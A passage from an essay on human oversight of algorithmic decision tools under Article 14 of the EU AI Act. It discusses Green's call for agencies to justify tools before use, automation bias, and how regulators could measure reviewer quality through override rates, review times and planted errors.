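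Green would require agencies to justify a tool before they adopt it. They would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that the tool is trustworthy, and that staff make better decisions with it. He proposes testing people and the tool together, first with lay people and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case. His proposal would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police.

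The best argument for these laws is that human oversight sometimes works and the law can improve the conditions for it. The Dane County judges made fewer mistakes than their risk score would have made alone, and the Allegheny County workers caught many wrong scores when they could check the original records. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) accept that a human reviewer can't prevent every error but call automation bias a "tractable" problem. They recommend standards for what users must understand, consistent interface design and regular reviews of an organisation's procedures. A reviewer can also hear from the person affected and correct a false record, which matters even if average accuracy stays the same.

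Besides human oversight, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to meet standards for data, accuracy and risk management. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after those measures. A drawback of Green's approach is that people remain subject to unaided human mistakes while an agency tests a useful tool and seeks public approval for it.

This reply answers the claim that human oversight is generally ineffective, but it does not meet Green's demand for evidence. The Dane County and Allegheny County results come from particular tools, staff and sources of information, so they give an agency with a different tool little basis for assuming that its own reviewers will do as well. Better oversight also does not address his objection to tools that would be unjust even if they were accurate.

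### What a regulator could ask for

The easiest evidence to collect is how often reviewers override the tool and how long they take. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions for employers, including whether overseers can adjust rankings and whether their disagreements lead to changes in the system. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, or that do not rise as the work becomes more complex.

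Very short reviews, such as Cigna's, are strong evidence that nobody read the file, but a long review doesn't prove that someone did. Override rates are harder to interpret because they don't show whether the overrides were correct. If a tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a perfect reviewer overrides those 50, for a rate of 5%. A reviewer who overrides 50 cases at random has the same rate but corrects only two or three errors and changes about 47 right answers to wrong ones.

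*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, argues that someone who never overrides a tool known to make errors is not reviewing it. This holds only if the person has reviewed enough cases. If a tool errs once in 1,000 cases, a careful reviewer has about an 82% chance of seeing no errors in 200.

An organisation can tell these reviewers apart by planting errors, because it then knows which cases are wrong. It should mix the planted errors with correct cases, since someone who rejects everything would catch every error. It also needs to plant enough of them, because if reviewers catch 40 of 50, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends testing reviewers periodically without the tool, to check that they can still do the task themselves.

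The planted errors must resemble the tool's real ones, and the organisation must remove them before they affect anyone. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge staff. Reviewers may also learn to score well without reviewing any better. A regulator could reduce these risks by asking for team-level results and choosing some of the test cases itself.

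To detect discrimination, a regulator would also need to compare decisions made with and without the tool. Green suggests checking overrides for racial disparities. The most useful records would therefore include the reviewer's first judgment, the tool's advice, the final decision and, if the organisation can find out, what happened afterwards.
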